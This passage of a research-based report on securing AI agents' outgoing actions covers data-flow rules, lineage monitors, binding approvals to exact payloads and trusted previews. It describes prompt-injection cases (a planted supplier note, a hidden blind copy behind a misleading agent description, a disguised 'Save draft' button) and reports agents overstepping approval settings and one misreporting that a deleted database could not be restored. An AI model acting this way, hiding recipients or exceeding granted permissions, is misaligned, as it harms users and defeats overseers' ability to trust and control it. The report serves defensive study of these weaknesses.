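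Rules of this kind are easy to write and to add to an existing agent, but they flag too much by design, because every later comment matches once a key has appeared. They can also miss real flows. If the agent built the workbook yesterday and sends it today, today's log may not show the agent reading the ledger.

Data flow control, developed by DAPLab at Columbia, works at the level of individual database records. A rule specifies a source table, a destination, a condition on the records used to produce each result, and what happens if the condition fails. The software can remove the offending rows or stop the whole query. For the invoice task, a rule might require every figure sent to the auditor to combine at least ten ledger entries.

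*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes software that enforces such rules by rewriting each query so that the database checks the rule's condition while computing the answer. In tests on five database systems, this added almost no time. There is little over-tainting (restricting results unnecessarily), because a result inherits restrictions only from the records that contributed to it.

This precision applies only within a single query. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, points out that a series of queries can break a policy even if no single query does. For example, an agent might copy ledger rows into a temporary table and read them from there. DAPLab lists tracking across several steps as future work.

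*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from databases to other tools by treating each tool call as a new row in a table. On four benchmarks, the system cut attack success rates from 30–74 per cent to 0.2–14 per cent. These benchmarks mostly require checking one call at a time, and the researchers leave the case where data passes through several tools for future work.

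### Tracking only what the model used

Several systems from 2026 try to identify which inputs influenced an output, so that only those inputs pass on their labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels in a test with the small model Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. At a gate, a missing label is more serious than a surplus one, because it can let bank details out, while a surplus label leads to a needless question for the user. Such estimates are therefore safer for deciding which warnings to show first than for releasing data without a check.

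*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs data flows after a run has ended. It also looks for cases where data influenced the choice of an action or resurfaced much later. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522 on a combined measure of missed flows and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The researchers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that motivated NeuroTaint, so the comparison favours their system. Because NeuroTaint works offline, it is better suited to audits than to a gate that has to decide before a message is sent.

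*PACE* (2026) decides before the call runs. It freezes the arguments, traces where each one came from, and compares the call's effects with what the user's request permits. Its event record is append-only, so another program can recheck the decision without running the agent again.

### The lineage of the invoice workbook

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) study a close variant of the invoice task, in which an attacker causes the leak. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

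As with the manager's workbook, the user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, so the gate can detect the violation only by relating the call to earlier steps. The researchers call this a cumulative violation. The gate can detect a local violation, such as a message to a prohibited recipient, from the call alone.

The manager's restriction lets the auditor receive the ledger's totals but not its rows, and a reader list can't express that. If the auditor is on the ledger's list, the agent may send the raw rows. If the auditor isn't, the agent can't send the totals either, because it calculated them from the ledger. The rule also has to cover what happens to the data before it is sent, which in this case is adding up the rows.

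Hossain and colleagues' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, includes a monitor that keeps the necessary record. It logs the calls the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and never relies on the agent's own description of them. From this log it builds a graph of which files the agent derived from which others, where it copied them and whom it gave access. The graph follows one lineage rule, that an output inherits the ancestry of all its inputs:

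```
ancestry(reconciliation.xlsx)  includes
    ancestry(ledger) ∪ ancestry(supplier invoices)
```

The workbook keeps these ancestors even if the agent renames it or builds it through several intermediate files. The rule is deliberately cautious because it also covers inputs that may have left no trace in the output.

A proper totals-only file would have the same ancestors as the workbook, because the agent would have calculated it from the same rows. A gate that checked only ancestry would therefore block the email the manager asked for. The gate also has to check whether the agent produced each sheet by adding up rows or by copying them, and compare that with the user's instruction.

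Before each consequential action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown**, if its record of the relevant steps is incomplete.
- **Violation**, if the record is complete and the action would break the user's policy.
- **Allowed**, in all other cases.

Because the test for completeness comes first, a gap in the log never counts as evidence that an action is safe.

### How well the monitor detects violations

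In addition to a user study of the approval screen, Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers, using tasks in email and calendars, cloud documents and procurement. They gave it 120 checkpoints at which the next action would break the user's policy. It detected 107 (89.2 per cent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 95.0 per cent of the local violations and 86.2 per cent of the cumulative ones. On 120 harmless checkpoints, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

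Without lineage (the links between files), the share of cumulative violations detected fell from 86.2 to 60.0 per cent. Without any memory of earlier steps, it fell to 20.0 per cent. Removing the comparison with the user's policy raised false alerts from 5 to 15 in 120, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for checking against the user's own restriction.

They also ran two small language models as agents, with and without a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns:

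| Agent | Gate | Unsafe effects executed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented most of the harm, but each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Checks took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no further calls to a language model.

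These results depend on a complete log. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor detected only 63.8 per cent of the cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7 per cent. Many companies would start with an incomplete log, because not all their tools report what they read and write. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 120 violating checkpoints are scripted variants of 24 attack templates.

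Half the test cases were violations, which is far more than a company should expect. The scanner example used an invented rate of 50 bad actions in 10,000. At that rate, a gate with this test's error rates that stopped both violations and unknowns would hold about 47 of the bad actions and about 580 harmless ones, so only about one held action in 13 would be a real violation. A company therefore has to decide carefully what happens to held actions.

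### When to block and when to ask

A gate should request approval when someone with the authority to release the data might reasonably grant it. For example, there may be a good reason to show Marco the sales figures early. Microsoft's design sends the request to the agent's user, here Alex. But Alex may have permission to read the figures without having the authority to release them. A company should record who may release each kind of data and send the request to that person.

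Blocking is right when no answer from the user could make the action acceptable, such as sending another customer's medical records. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides its rules similarly. Its "hard invariants" apply to every task, and one forbids outgoing network actions that derive from injected content. Its "procedural obligations" set conditions for an action to go ahead, for example when the origin of an argument is uncertain.

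A user's agreement to release data should cover only one message. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users remove the confidentiality label from data, but left this out of Prudentia because whether it is appropriate depends so much on the situation. If the finance manager relabelled the ledger as readable by the auditor, every later message to the auditor could include raw rows.

When the verdict is "unknown", Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the action to a reviewer and stating what evidence is missing, instead of blocking it. This would save some of the harmless work that is otherwise blocked because logs are incomplete. The gate should still block the action if the available part of the log shows a violation.

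In the invoice case, the manager has already specified "summary totals only", so there is nothing to ask. The gate should block the workbook and return the reason to the agent, so that the agent can build a new file from the totals. The system built by Summers, Raghunath and colleagues does this by returning the broken rule and the sources the agent may use instead.

But explanations can also leak information. The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", so that a refusal reveals nothing about the protected records. This makes sense for an assistant that answers questions from strangers. The finance manager's agent has already read the invoice rows, so a detailed explanation reveals little new, as long as it stays inside the company.

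## What goes wrong when a user approves a tool call instead of its content?

Suppose the agent rebuilds the workbook so that it contains only the totals. The scan and the data-flow rules find nothing wrong, and the finance manager confirms when the gate asks. If the software stores only that the manager approved the mail tool, the same confirmation would also release a workbook with the bank details back in it.

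### What a confirmation can name

A confirmation can name anything from a whole session to one exact result. The table runs from the loosest to the tightest:

| The confirmation names | The manager says yes to | What could still change in the invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| The session | "This agent may use its tools today" | Everything, including the tool: the agent could post the ledger on a website instead |
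| The tool | "This agent may send email" | The recipient, the text, the attachment and the sending account |
| The tool and some arguments | "This agent may email auditor@example.com" | The text and the attachment, including its second sheet |
| The full payload | This text and this workbook, from this account to this address | The people who receive it, if the address belongs to a group whose membership changes |
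| The resolved effect | The same email, delivered to these named people | Only what the recipients do with it afterwards |

The resolved effect is what the email does once software has looked up aliases, links and default settings.

Even a confirmation that stores the whole tool call doesn't cover the payload if the call identifies it only by file name. The call to `send_email` contains only the name `reconciliation.xlsx`, so it stays the same if the agent saves a new version under that name. Shell commands have the same gap. A user who approves `python send_report.py` approves a file name, while the script in the file determines what gets sent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent that addresses this by evaluating the contents of a file the agent writes and then runs.

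Approving only a goal leaves even more unapproved than approving a tool call. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of telling an agent with live credentials to "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent then works out the students, grades and recipients while acting, so nobody has approved any of them. The slides recommend that the agent first prepare an exact proposal without carrying it out. For a make-up quiz, the proposal lists the student, the opening and closing times, a hash of the questions, and conditions that must still hold, such as nobody having attempted the quiz.

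Commercial agents mostly ask users to approve single commands or tool calls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production systems and found that 15 pause for a person's approval. Some also let the user grant permission for a whole session, and the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan. The most common way to reduce prompts is an "always allow" button, which turns approval of one call into a standing grant that covers similar later actions without another prompt. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, give the example of an email tool where one click lets the agent send any attachment to any recipient.

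Permissions can also be looser than the settings suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the setting on "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and its explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's request. A draft stays in the mailbox, so this was less serious than sending an email. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, old sessions kept the permissions users had given them, and the researchers found no way to withdraw a folder permission within the app. ChatGPT asked about every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date.

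### Four faults and their repairs

Confirmations fail in four distinct ways, and a repair for one often leaves the others in place.

If a manager's confirmation names only the mail tool, the agent can send the wrong thing even when the software works as designed. Das (2026) points out in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, that consent for a session doesn't cover the arguments of any call, so software can treat approval of a search as approval of a transfer.

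Automated reviewers make a similar mistake. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the reviewer let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated an earlier or vaguer approval as consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The percentage is rough with only 52 cases, but the pattern is informative because the reviewer had access to all the user's messages and still misjudged what they covered. A confirmation that names the payload would fix this, because nobody would have to guess what the user had approved.

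A confirmation that names every argument still fails if the arguments change before execution. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists two versions of this fault: the approval covers an earlier object than the final one, or something modifies the action after the decision. Both can happen without an attacker. Some software might ask the model to write the call again after the pause, and the model may word the email differently or pick another file. The gate can prevent this by comparing hashes just before sending, or by sending its own stored copy of the payload. Hossain and colleagues list binding the review to the exact action as one of their design principles.

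Software can also reuse a confirmation for another call. For example, an email might go out on Monday exactly as a manager approved it, and on Tuesday the software might use the same confirmation to send a different email. Checking Monday's payload would not prevent this, because that payload matched what the manager approved. The software can prevent it by tying each confirmation to one pending action and marking the confirmation as used.

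*ADR-132* (2026), a design record for agent software in the web publishing system TYPO3, documents two flaws in how the software handled approvals. The software pauses an agent before a batch of tool calls and waits for a decision. Only one of its two approval routes compared a hash of the displayed batch with a hash of the pending one, so a reviewer using the other route could approve a batch that it had never displayed. The route that did compare hashes did so too early, because the agent could move on to a new batch before the decision took effect. In the repaired version, every decision carries the hash of the batch that the reviewer saw, and the software locks the run against other decisions before comparing hashes. If they differ, nothing runs and the new batch goes back for review.

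According to the same record, when the software failed to save an approval, it used to log a warning and continue, so an agent could take a destructive action with nothing saved to show who had approved it. Now a batch that changes anything runs only if the software has saved the approval. A batch that only reads data can still continue if the save fails, and a refusal takes effect even if the software can't save it, because a refusal executes nothing.

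A record can also exist and still be useless. Suppose the auditor reports receiving the suppliers' bank details, and the company finds this in its log:

```
run 4182    send_email    approved = true
```

The company can't tell from this entry whether the manager overlooked the second sheet or the workbook changed after the manager approved it. In the first case it should improve the preview, and in the second it should repair the gate. If the entry also held the content hashes of the approved and sent payloads, the company could compare them to see whether the workbook had changed.

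The agent's own report is also not evidence, according to the UT Austin slides. In their example from July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database and told its user the data could not be restored, but a restore worked.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Many developers leave the pause for approval to an agent runtime, the software that passes tool calls between the model and the tools. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) audited ten of these products and tested, among other things, whether the action that runs after a pause is the one the reviewer approved.

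The researchers wrote a test program for each runtime and replaced the language model with a stand-in that produces fixed output, so that the results would not depend on a model's behaviour. They ran nine of the ten runtimes and read the released code of the other, OpenClaw, because it needs a real model. smolagents has no approval mechanism, while CrewAI and AutoGen each have two, which gives twelve rows in the results. The researchers could measure binding in eight of them. Binding makes a confirmation valid only for the payload whose content hash it names, although the researchers also accepted other methods with the same result.

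The grade depends on who could change the action after the reviewer approves it. The reviewer's own edits don't count against the runtime. A runtime fails if anyone who can use its documented function for resuming a paused run can also change what executes. It gets a partial grade if those users can't change what executes, but someone who can write to the database where it stores paused runs can. It passes if neither can.

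| Grade | Runtime | Treatment of the approved arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | OpenAI Agents SDK | Ties each call's identifier to one fixed form of its arguments and rejects a resumed run that differs |
| Pass | AutoGen, approval of code | Runs exactly the code that the reviewer approved |
| Pass | MCP Python SDK | Keeps the arguments on the tool's server during the pause |
| Partial | Google ADK | Rejected all five mismatched confirmations, but trusts its own stored sessions |
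| Fail | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, and CrewAI's check before each call | Run the arguments present at execution without making sure that they are the approved ones |

Three rows pass, one passes partially and four fail. The researchers rate the CrewAI fault as low in severity. The passing designs either compare the arguments with the approved ones or prevent others from accessing the arguments. Both methods add little overhead, and other products already use them. In separate attacks on Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the researchers could not substitute a different action after approval because the toolkit's hash covers the whole action.

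MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools) passed, but the user's answer to its approval form does not identify a particular action, even though the server keeps the arguments unchanged. In the separate attacks, the researchers therefore rated MCP as only partly resistant to changes after approval.

Installing the latest version may not help either. An earlier report described the fault in Agno for releases up to 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested. A company that depends on a runtime's pause should therefore test the version it has installed.

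The audit also found no approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned true-or-false value or a flag in the run's state. Anyone who can write to that state can alter the record, so it would not settle a dispute between the company and its auditor.

The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the binding results, because it comes from reading the runtimes' programming interfaces. The researchers marked 32 cells of their results as judgements from code or documentation and left them out of their counts, including every cell on verifiable records and on trusted previews, and OpenClaw's whole row. The researchers also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them, so the audit does not grade these proprietary products, which are among the most widely used coding agents. The audit tested only each runtime's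 default behaviour, and a careful developer can add the missing comparison.

The usual way to fix the record is to add a digital signature. The reviewer's phone or computer signs the content hash with a private key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF and not yet a standard, proposes a format for such records. The device signs only after verifying the user, and the record can still be checked outside the company and the agent's software. For most internal email, a protected log that contains the content hash is probably enough. A signature is worth the extra work when someone outside the company may later doubt the log.

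### Why an approval of the run always fails

Kodathala and colleagues also measured how much difference binding makes. They built a gateway, which works much like the gate in this report, and gave it several modes that each leave out a particular protection. In the unbound mode, the reviewer confirms with a passkey on a separate device, but the confirmation names only the run or the session. The researchers then had a scripted agent misbehave and checked a simulated ledger, rather than the agent's report, to see what had happened.

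In four of the paper's scenarios, something changes after the reviewer approves. The agent alters the arguments, reuses a spent confirmation, extends a permission to a new recipient, or relies on a file link that now points somewhere else. All four attacks succeeded in every trial in the unbound mode, and none succeeded in the full gateway.

One-time codes, like those that banks send by text message, did no better against altered arguments or changed links. Both attacks succeeded every time, because a code proves that the user responded but does not identify the action. Even a system with strong proof of the user's identity therefore still needs a record of what they approved.

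These results follow from the design, as the researchers acknowledge. The two kinds of gate apply different tests before they release an action:

```
names the run:      release if  current run = approved run
names the payload:  release if  hash(current payload) = hash(approved payload)
```

The first test doesn't include the payload, so changing the payload can't affect the result. The second test fails after any change to the payload. More trials would therefore give the same results. The trials confirm that the software applies its tests correctly, but they can't measure how often agents change a payload in ordinary work.

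The researchers used simulated reviewers, which matters little here because the change comes after the reviewer has decided. It does affect one figure, the 20 per cent of trials in which the attempt to reach a new recipient succeeded in the other bound modes. Those modes offer no standing grants, so the attempt appeared as a new request, and the simulated reviewer missed the changed recipient at a rate the researchers had assumed.

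They also analysed the designs with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. Tamarin proved, for any number of sessions, that the full gateway executes only what the reviewer approved. The unbound design failed the same check. The proof assumes that the reviewer decides from the trusted part of the display, that the display matches what the device signs, and that only the user can register a device.

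### The case for asking less often

A serious argument for loose confirmations is that people do not put up with constant prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of those rules covered programs that can run any code, so they allowed almost everything. At some point, 62 per cent of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If strict prompts lead users to switch them off, those users may end up with less protection than under a looser system.

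Long tasks add to the problem because an agent that stops for a question at midnight may do nothing until morning. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated reviewer complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, though these customers may have differed from the rest before they adopted it.

How often the gate prompts and what each confirmation covers are separate choices. The invoice task might take forty tool calls, mostly to read files and build the workbook, with only one that sends anything outside the company. The gate can let the others run without a prompt and bind the manager's confirmation to that one email. When Kodathala and colleagues ran the AgentDojo benchmark's 97 harmless tasks through their bound designs, all of them finished, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The reviewers were simulated and never refused a harmless request, as real reviewers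 sometimes would.

For recurring actions, a narrower standing grant can reduce the number of prompts without allowing every use of a tool. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers choices such as allowing searches in one folder and prompts the user again when a call goes beyond what they have allowed. They replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers, containing 291 calls that crossed such a boundary. A standing grant for a tool or a whole server caught none of them, and ConLeash caught 278. Claude Code's automated reviewer caught six, but it is meant to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves. Many of the crossings may have been harmless, and the researchers labelled them using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favours their system.

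In a small study of 16 users, ConLeash let 41.9 per cent of tool calls go ahead under an earlier permission. Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, where each such grant had a limit, compared with 13.3 per cent under ordinary tool-level prompts. ConLeash uses a language model to classify each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average, so it would slow down an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

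A narrower grant still doesn't specify exactly what the agent will send. If the manager lets the agent send the auditor any file in the reports folder, and the workbook with the bank details is in that folder, the agent is allowed to send it. Such grants suit cases where the user would accept anything within the limits, like a daily status message with a fixed format.

Checking content is harder when there are many outgoing messages. A single confirmation can bind a whole batch, as it does in TYPO3, so a user can approve two hundred customer letters with one click. But someone still has to read all two hundred, and binding doesn't make that faster. If the company lets the reviewer read only a sample, it accepts that the confirmation covers letters nobody has read.

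When nobody is available to confirm, the UT Austin slides advise against treating silence as permission. The agent should stop the action and leave a short account of what it found and proposes, and it can continue with other work in the meantime. The auditor's email would wait until morning, a delay that matters little for a quarterly reconciliation. For urgent messages, the company can name a second reviewer in advance.

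Anthropic argues strongly for fewer approval prompts, but it makes an exception for data that leaves the workspace. It designed its automated reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

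## What must a preview show, and who must write it?

Even a confirmation bound to the payload gives little protection if the preview showed only the agent's sentence "summary totals attached". The finance manager would approve the workbook without seeing its second sheet.

Engineers met this problem in the 1990s with digital signatures. A signing program works on the bytes of a file, while the person signing sees the file displayed on a screen. Specialists use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the two match. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase in 1998.

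Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) showed in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* that ordinary office files could easily break the requirement. They describe an expense form that shows small amounts to the manager who approves it and larger ones to the clerk who pays. They then built Word, Excel, PDF and email documents whose visible text changed with the date, the reader's computer or a file on a remote server, depending on the format. Many signing products still accepted the signatures. Austria's electronic signature rules already limited signers to file formats that exclude "dynamic changes" and "invisibilities".

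In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object that "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong" as a principle, because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. The objection is literally correct, and it matters for email. An email often carries both a plain-text and a formatted version, and the recipient's mail program chooses which to display. A preview therefore has to show both versions or confirm that they match. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) avoided the ambiguity with a method that works directly only for plain text in the basic ASCII character set; richer content needs a defined layout language.

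European payment rules apply this principle, and Kodathala and colleagues take them as a model for agents. The code that approves a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either must make the code invalid.

### Why the agent can't write the preview

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the principle to AI agents and explains why the older solutions don't transfer directly. A hardware wallet, a small device for approving cryptocurrency payments, has its own screen, so malicious software on the computer can't change what the owner reads. Many coding agents themselves write the description that the user approves, and the agent is the component an attacker is most likely to have taken over.

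Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express the fault as a difference in inputs. In simplified form:

```
usual prompt:      display = f(labels on the page, the model's text)
trusted preview:   display = g(the actual action, the user's instruction)
```

An attacker who planted text on a web page can influence both inputs of `f` and so make a harmful action look harmless. The attacker can also influence the action itself, but the display will show that change.

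Agent-written descriptions can also be wrong when there is no attacker. An agent that attaches the wrong workbook by mistake will usually describe the one it meant to attach. That description matches the user's instruction because the agent has misunderstood what it is sending.

Weng sets four conditions for a sound approval:

- Software outside the agent builds the display from the action itself.
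- The display includes every fact that matters for security.
- The agent can't draw on the display, cover it or answer it.
- No other action can run under the same approval.

No software can decode every possible action, so Weng relaxes the condition about facts. When the software can't classify something, it must label it as impossible to inspect and never present it as safe. Weng built the decoder and the binding, but only assumed a display that the agent can't reach.

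The decoder labelled 87.0 per cent of 28,798 ordinary commands as impossible to inspect, and a user who saw that many warnings would soon ignore them. It also let through 10.0 per cent of 1,330 harmful uses of trusted command-line tools without a warning. Trusting more tools would reduce the warnings but let more harmful commands through. A gate for mail and files should do better, because most letters and spreadsheets are easier to decode than shell commands, but it still needs to label attachments such as encrypted archives as impossible to inspect.

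### A hidden blind copy

Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which every word of the agent's description is true. A user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, prepares that email and adds a blind copy to an outside address. Its description reads:

```
Sending report.txt to boss@example.test
with the subject "Weekly report".
```

The researchers' gateway builds its own display from the tool call. Shortened and rearranged, it looks like this:

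```
SEND to "boss@example.test", "collector@example.test"
Risk: 2 recipients

arg.to:        "boss@example.test"         [recipient]
arg.bcc:       "collector@example.test"    [recipient]
arg.subject:   "Weekly report"             [text]
arg.body:      (the full text)             [text]

UNTRUSTED, written by the agent:
  Sending report.txt to boss@example.test ...
```

A reviewer who checks the agent's description against the request finds no discrepancy, however carefully they read, because the agent has left out the second address. The gateway's display shows that address in its title. All 15 language models that the researchers used as reviewers approved the agent's description and refused the gateway's version.

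### Rules for a trusted preview

Moving the writing from the agent to the gate is not sufficient, because the agent still chooses the values that the gate displays. Kodathala and colleagues designed their display around the ways in which a badly chosen value could mislead a reader. These are the rules that matter for outgoing messages:

| Rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| List every recipient in the title, including blind copies, and flag new ones | The reviewer checks the "To" line and misses an address in another field |
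| Put values in quotation marks and show their type | Two different actions look identical, for example when one contains the setting *true* and the other the word "true" |
| Replace invisible characters with a visible marker and a count | Blank characters push part of the message off the screen, or special characters change the order in which text appears |
| Cut long values short, with a warning and a button that shows the rest | One value fills the screen, and the reviewer doesn't realise that more follows |
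| Keep names chosen by the agent in a separate section, behind a fixed prefix | An argument that the agent has named "Verified recipient" looks like the gate's own finding |
| Mark the agent's explanation as untrusted and fold it away | The reviewer judges the explanation instead of the payload |

The rule about quotation marks and types helps meet a more general requirement that two different payloads must never produce the same display. The researchers run an automated test of their gateway for this. The approval form in the MCP standard failed the requirement. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through once the user accepted. The form forwards whatever text the tool's server supplies, and it passed on hundreds of blank characters unchanged. Under MCP's specification, sensitive questions belong on a separate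 web page, so the finding applies to developers who ask them through the simple form instead.

A display can also show a real value that is the wrong one to check. In the sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the approval card shows a name that the merchant chose, while the signed approval covers the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look the same. Similarly, an email address can carry any display name the sender chooses, so "Anna Weber, external auditor" doesn't prove whose address it is. The preview should show the address that the mail server will use. The researchers' gateway uses a standard encoded spelling for web and mail domains with letters from other alphabets, which exposes a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one. That spelling also makes legitimate foreign domains hard to read, so a gate might show both forms.

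Developers mostly have to build previews themselves. In the researchers' audit of ten agent runtimes, every runtime that passed structured arguments left the display to the developer. By their reading of the code, only OpenClaw supplies a card that reveals invisible characters and limits length.

### Tests with false descriptions

To measure the value of a trusted preview, Kodathala and colleagues replayed tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark through their gateway. They formed 609 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's. Just before the last consequential step of the user's task, the agent requested the attacker's action and described it as the step the user was expecting. Simulated approvers then decided, and the researchers counted the attacks that took effect:

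| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Trusted preview with the agent's text | Trusted preview without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what it sees with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it is visible | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

When the comparing approver has only the agent's description, it does no better than the trusting one, because the description matches the task. With the trusted preview, the comparing approver sees the attacker's action and refuses it. The remaining 0.03 consists of actions that the gateway's policy allows without approval, such as fetching a web page, so they had no preview.

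The preview made no difference for the trusting approver until the researchers removed the agent's text. Until then, the screen showed the true recipient next to a false sentence, and this approver relied on the false sentence.

Both approvers are extremes. The comparing approver checks the whole display against a correct version of the expected action, which no real reviewer has, and the researchers call it an upper bound. The trusting approver looks only at the agent's words. The estimates are also less precise than 609 pairs would suggest, because the pairs reuse only 26 attacker tasks. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.54 estimate is 0.42 to 0.65.

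A cautious designer should leave the agent's commentary out of the preview unless the reviewer needs it. The reviewer might need it if the recipients include an unexpected colleague, for example, because the agent may be able to explain that the user's own notes named that person. The gate can keep such an explanation behind a button, below the facts it concerns, so that the reviewer sees the payload first.

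### The cost of showing only part

Banks often show just the payee and the amount, which is sensible because the payer mostly cares about those two facts. The researchers tested the same short display on agents' actions, this time with truthful descriptions and an approver that reads the main fields but sometimes misses a difference. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short display and 6% with the full one. The short display left out the subject and text of an injected email, and any additional recipient.

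The researchers chose this approver's error rates themselves, assuming, for example, that it overlooks a changed name before the @ sign one time in five and a plainly different domain one time in twenty. Other assumptions would give other figures, but the short display would still omit the same facts. In the test with false descriptions, the trusting approver let through 18% of the attacks with the short display, compared with 5% with the full preview without the agent's text.

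In the same experiments, where the preview appeared hardly mattered. A trusted prompt on the agent's own computer did as well as one on the user's phone in every AgentDojo comparison, and in 137 of 140 comparisons with scripted attacks. The three exceptions came from an option for standing grants that only the phone version offered. However, no simulated attacker took control of the computer's screen, which is the attack a phone is meant to protect against, so a company worried about compromised computers still has a reason to use a separate device.

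### The Verifiable Action Card

Agents that work in a web browser need a different way to find the payload. Their tool call may be only "click element 12", and what the click sends depends on the form around the button.

Irshad and colleagues built a browser that reads this form before the click takes effect. It finds the address the form will send data to, the recipient, the amount and the path of any uploaded file, even if these are in hidden fields. It shows them on a card in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't alter or cover, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button. The card carries a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the user asked the agent only to read something and the agent is about to submit a form.

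In one example, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. A button on the page is labelled "Save draft" but sends 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary prompt repeats the label, so the user sees the action they asked for. The preview card instead shows a transfer, the stranger's address and the sum.

The software also compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones at the moment of sending. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of similar faults in coding agents, classes this as a check before execution rather than a log that someone reads afterwards.

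The researchers tried the browser on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks with five models, in 293 trials altogether:

| Prompt | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Repeats the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The zero is weaker evidence for previews than it appears, because the approver was a program that refused every action with a warning on its card. Software that blocked those actions automatically, and still made the comparison at the moment of sending, should have produced the same result without showing anyone a card. The test therefore supports the warning rules, at least against attacks the researchers designed themselves. They acknowledge that only a study with people can show how many users would catch the attacks. The 72 per cent is better evidence about display, since it shows how little protection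 a prompt gives when the attacker writes its text.

The card suits payments better than confidential data. It has one slot for a recipient, although an email may need several, and no slot for the message itself. The researchers also note that the card can't stop an agent from leaking information through the address of a page it opens.

### What outgoing data needs

A preview of outgoing data has to include the data. For the invoice email, that means opening the workbook. A gate that let the original version get as far as a preview might show this:

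```
reconciliation.xlsx
  Sheet "Totals"          12 rows
  Sheet "Line items"      1,840 rows
    Column F              1,840 supplier bank accounts
Built from:               ledger, supplier invoices
Your instruction:         "summary totals only"
```

The last line follows a recommendation by Hossain and colleagues to show the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge the action from memory. In the invoice case, the manager may have given the instruction an hour earlier, before forty tool calls.

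A preview should list everything the recipient will get, including the parts of a file that its usual program hides. A workbook can have hidden sheets, rows and columns, and a text document can have comments and deleted passages that are still stored in the file. An email reply often includes the whole earlier conversation below the new text.

Kain and colleagues built documents that can look different after a reviewer has approved them. Before making the preview, the gate can convert such a file into a fixed form, with values in place of formulas, dates and remote content, and then send that copy. If the recipient needs the live version, the preview should at least warn that the file's appearance can change.

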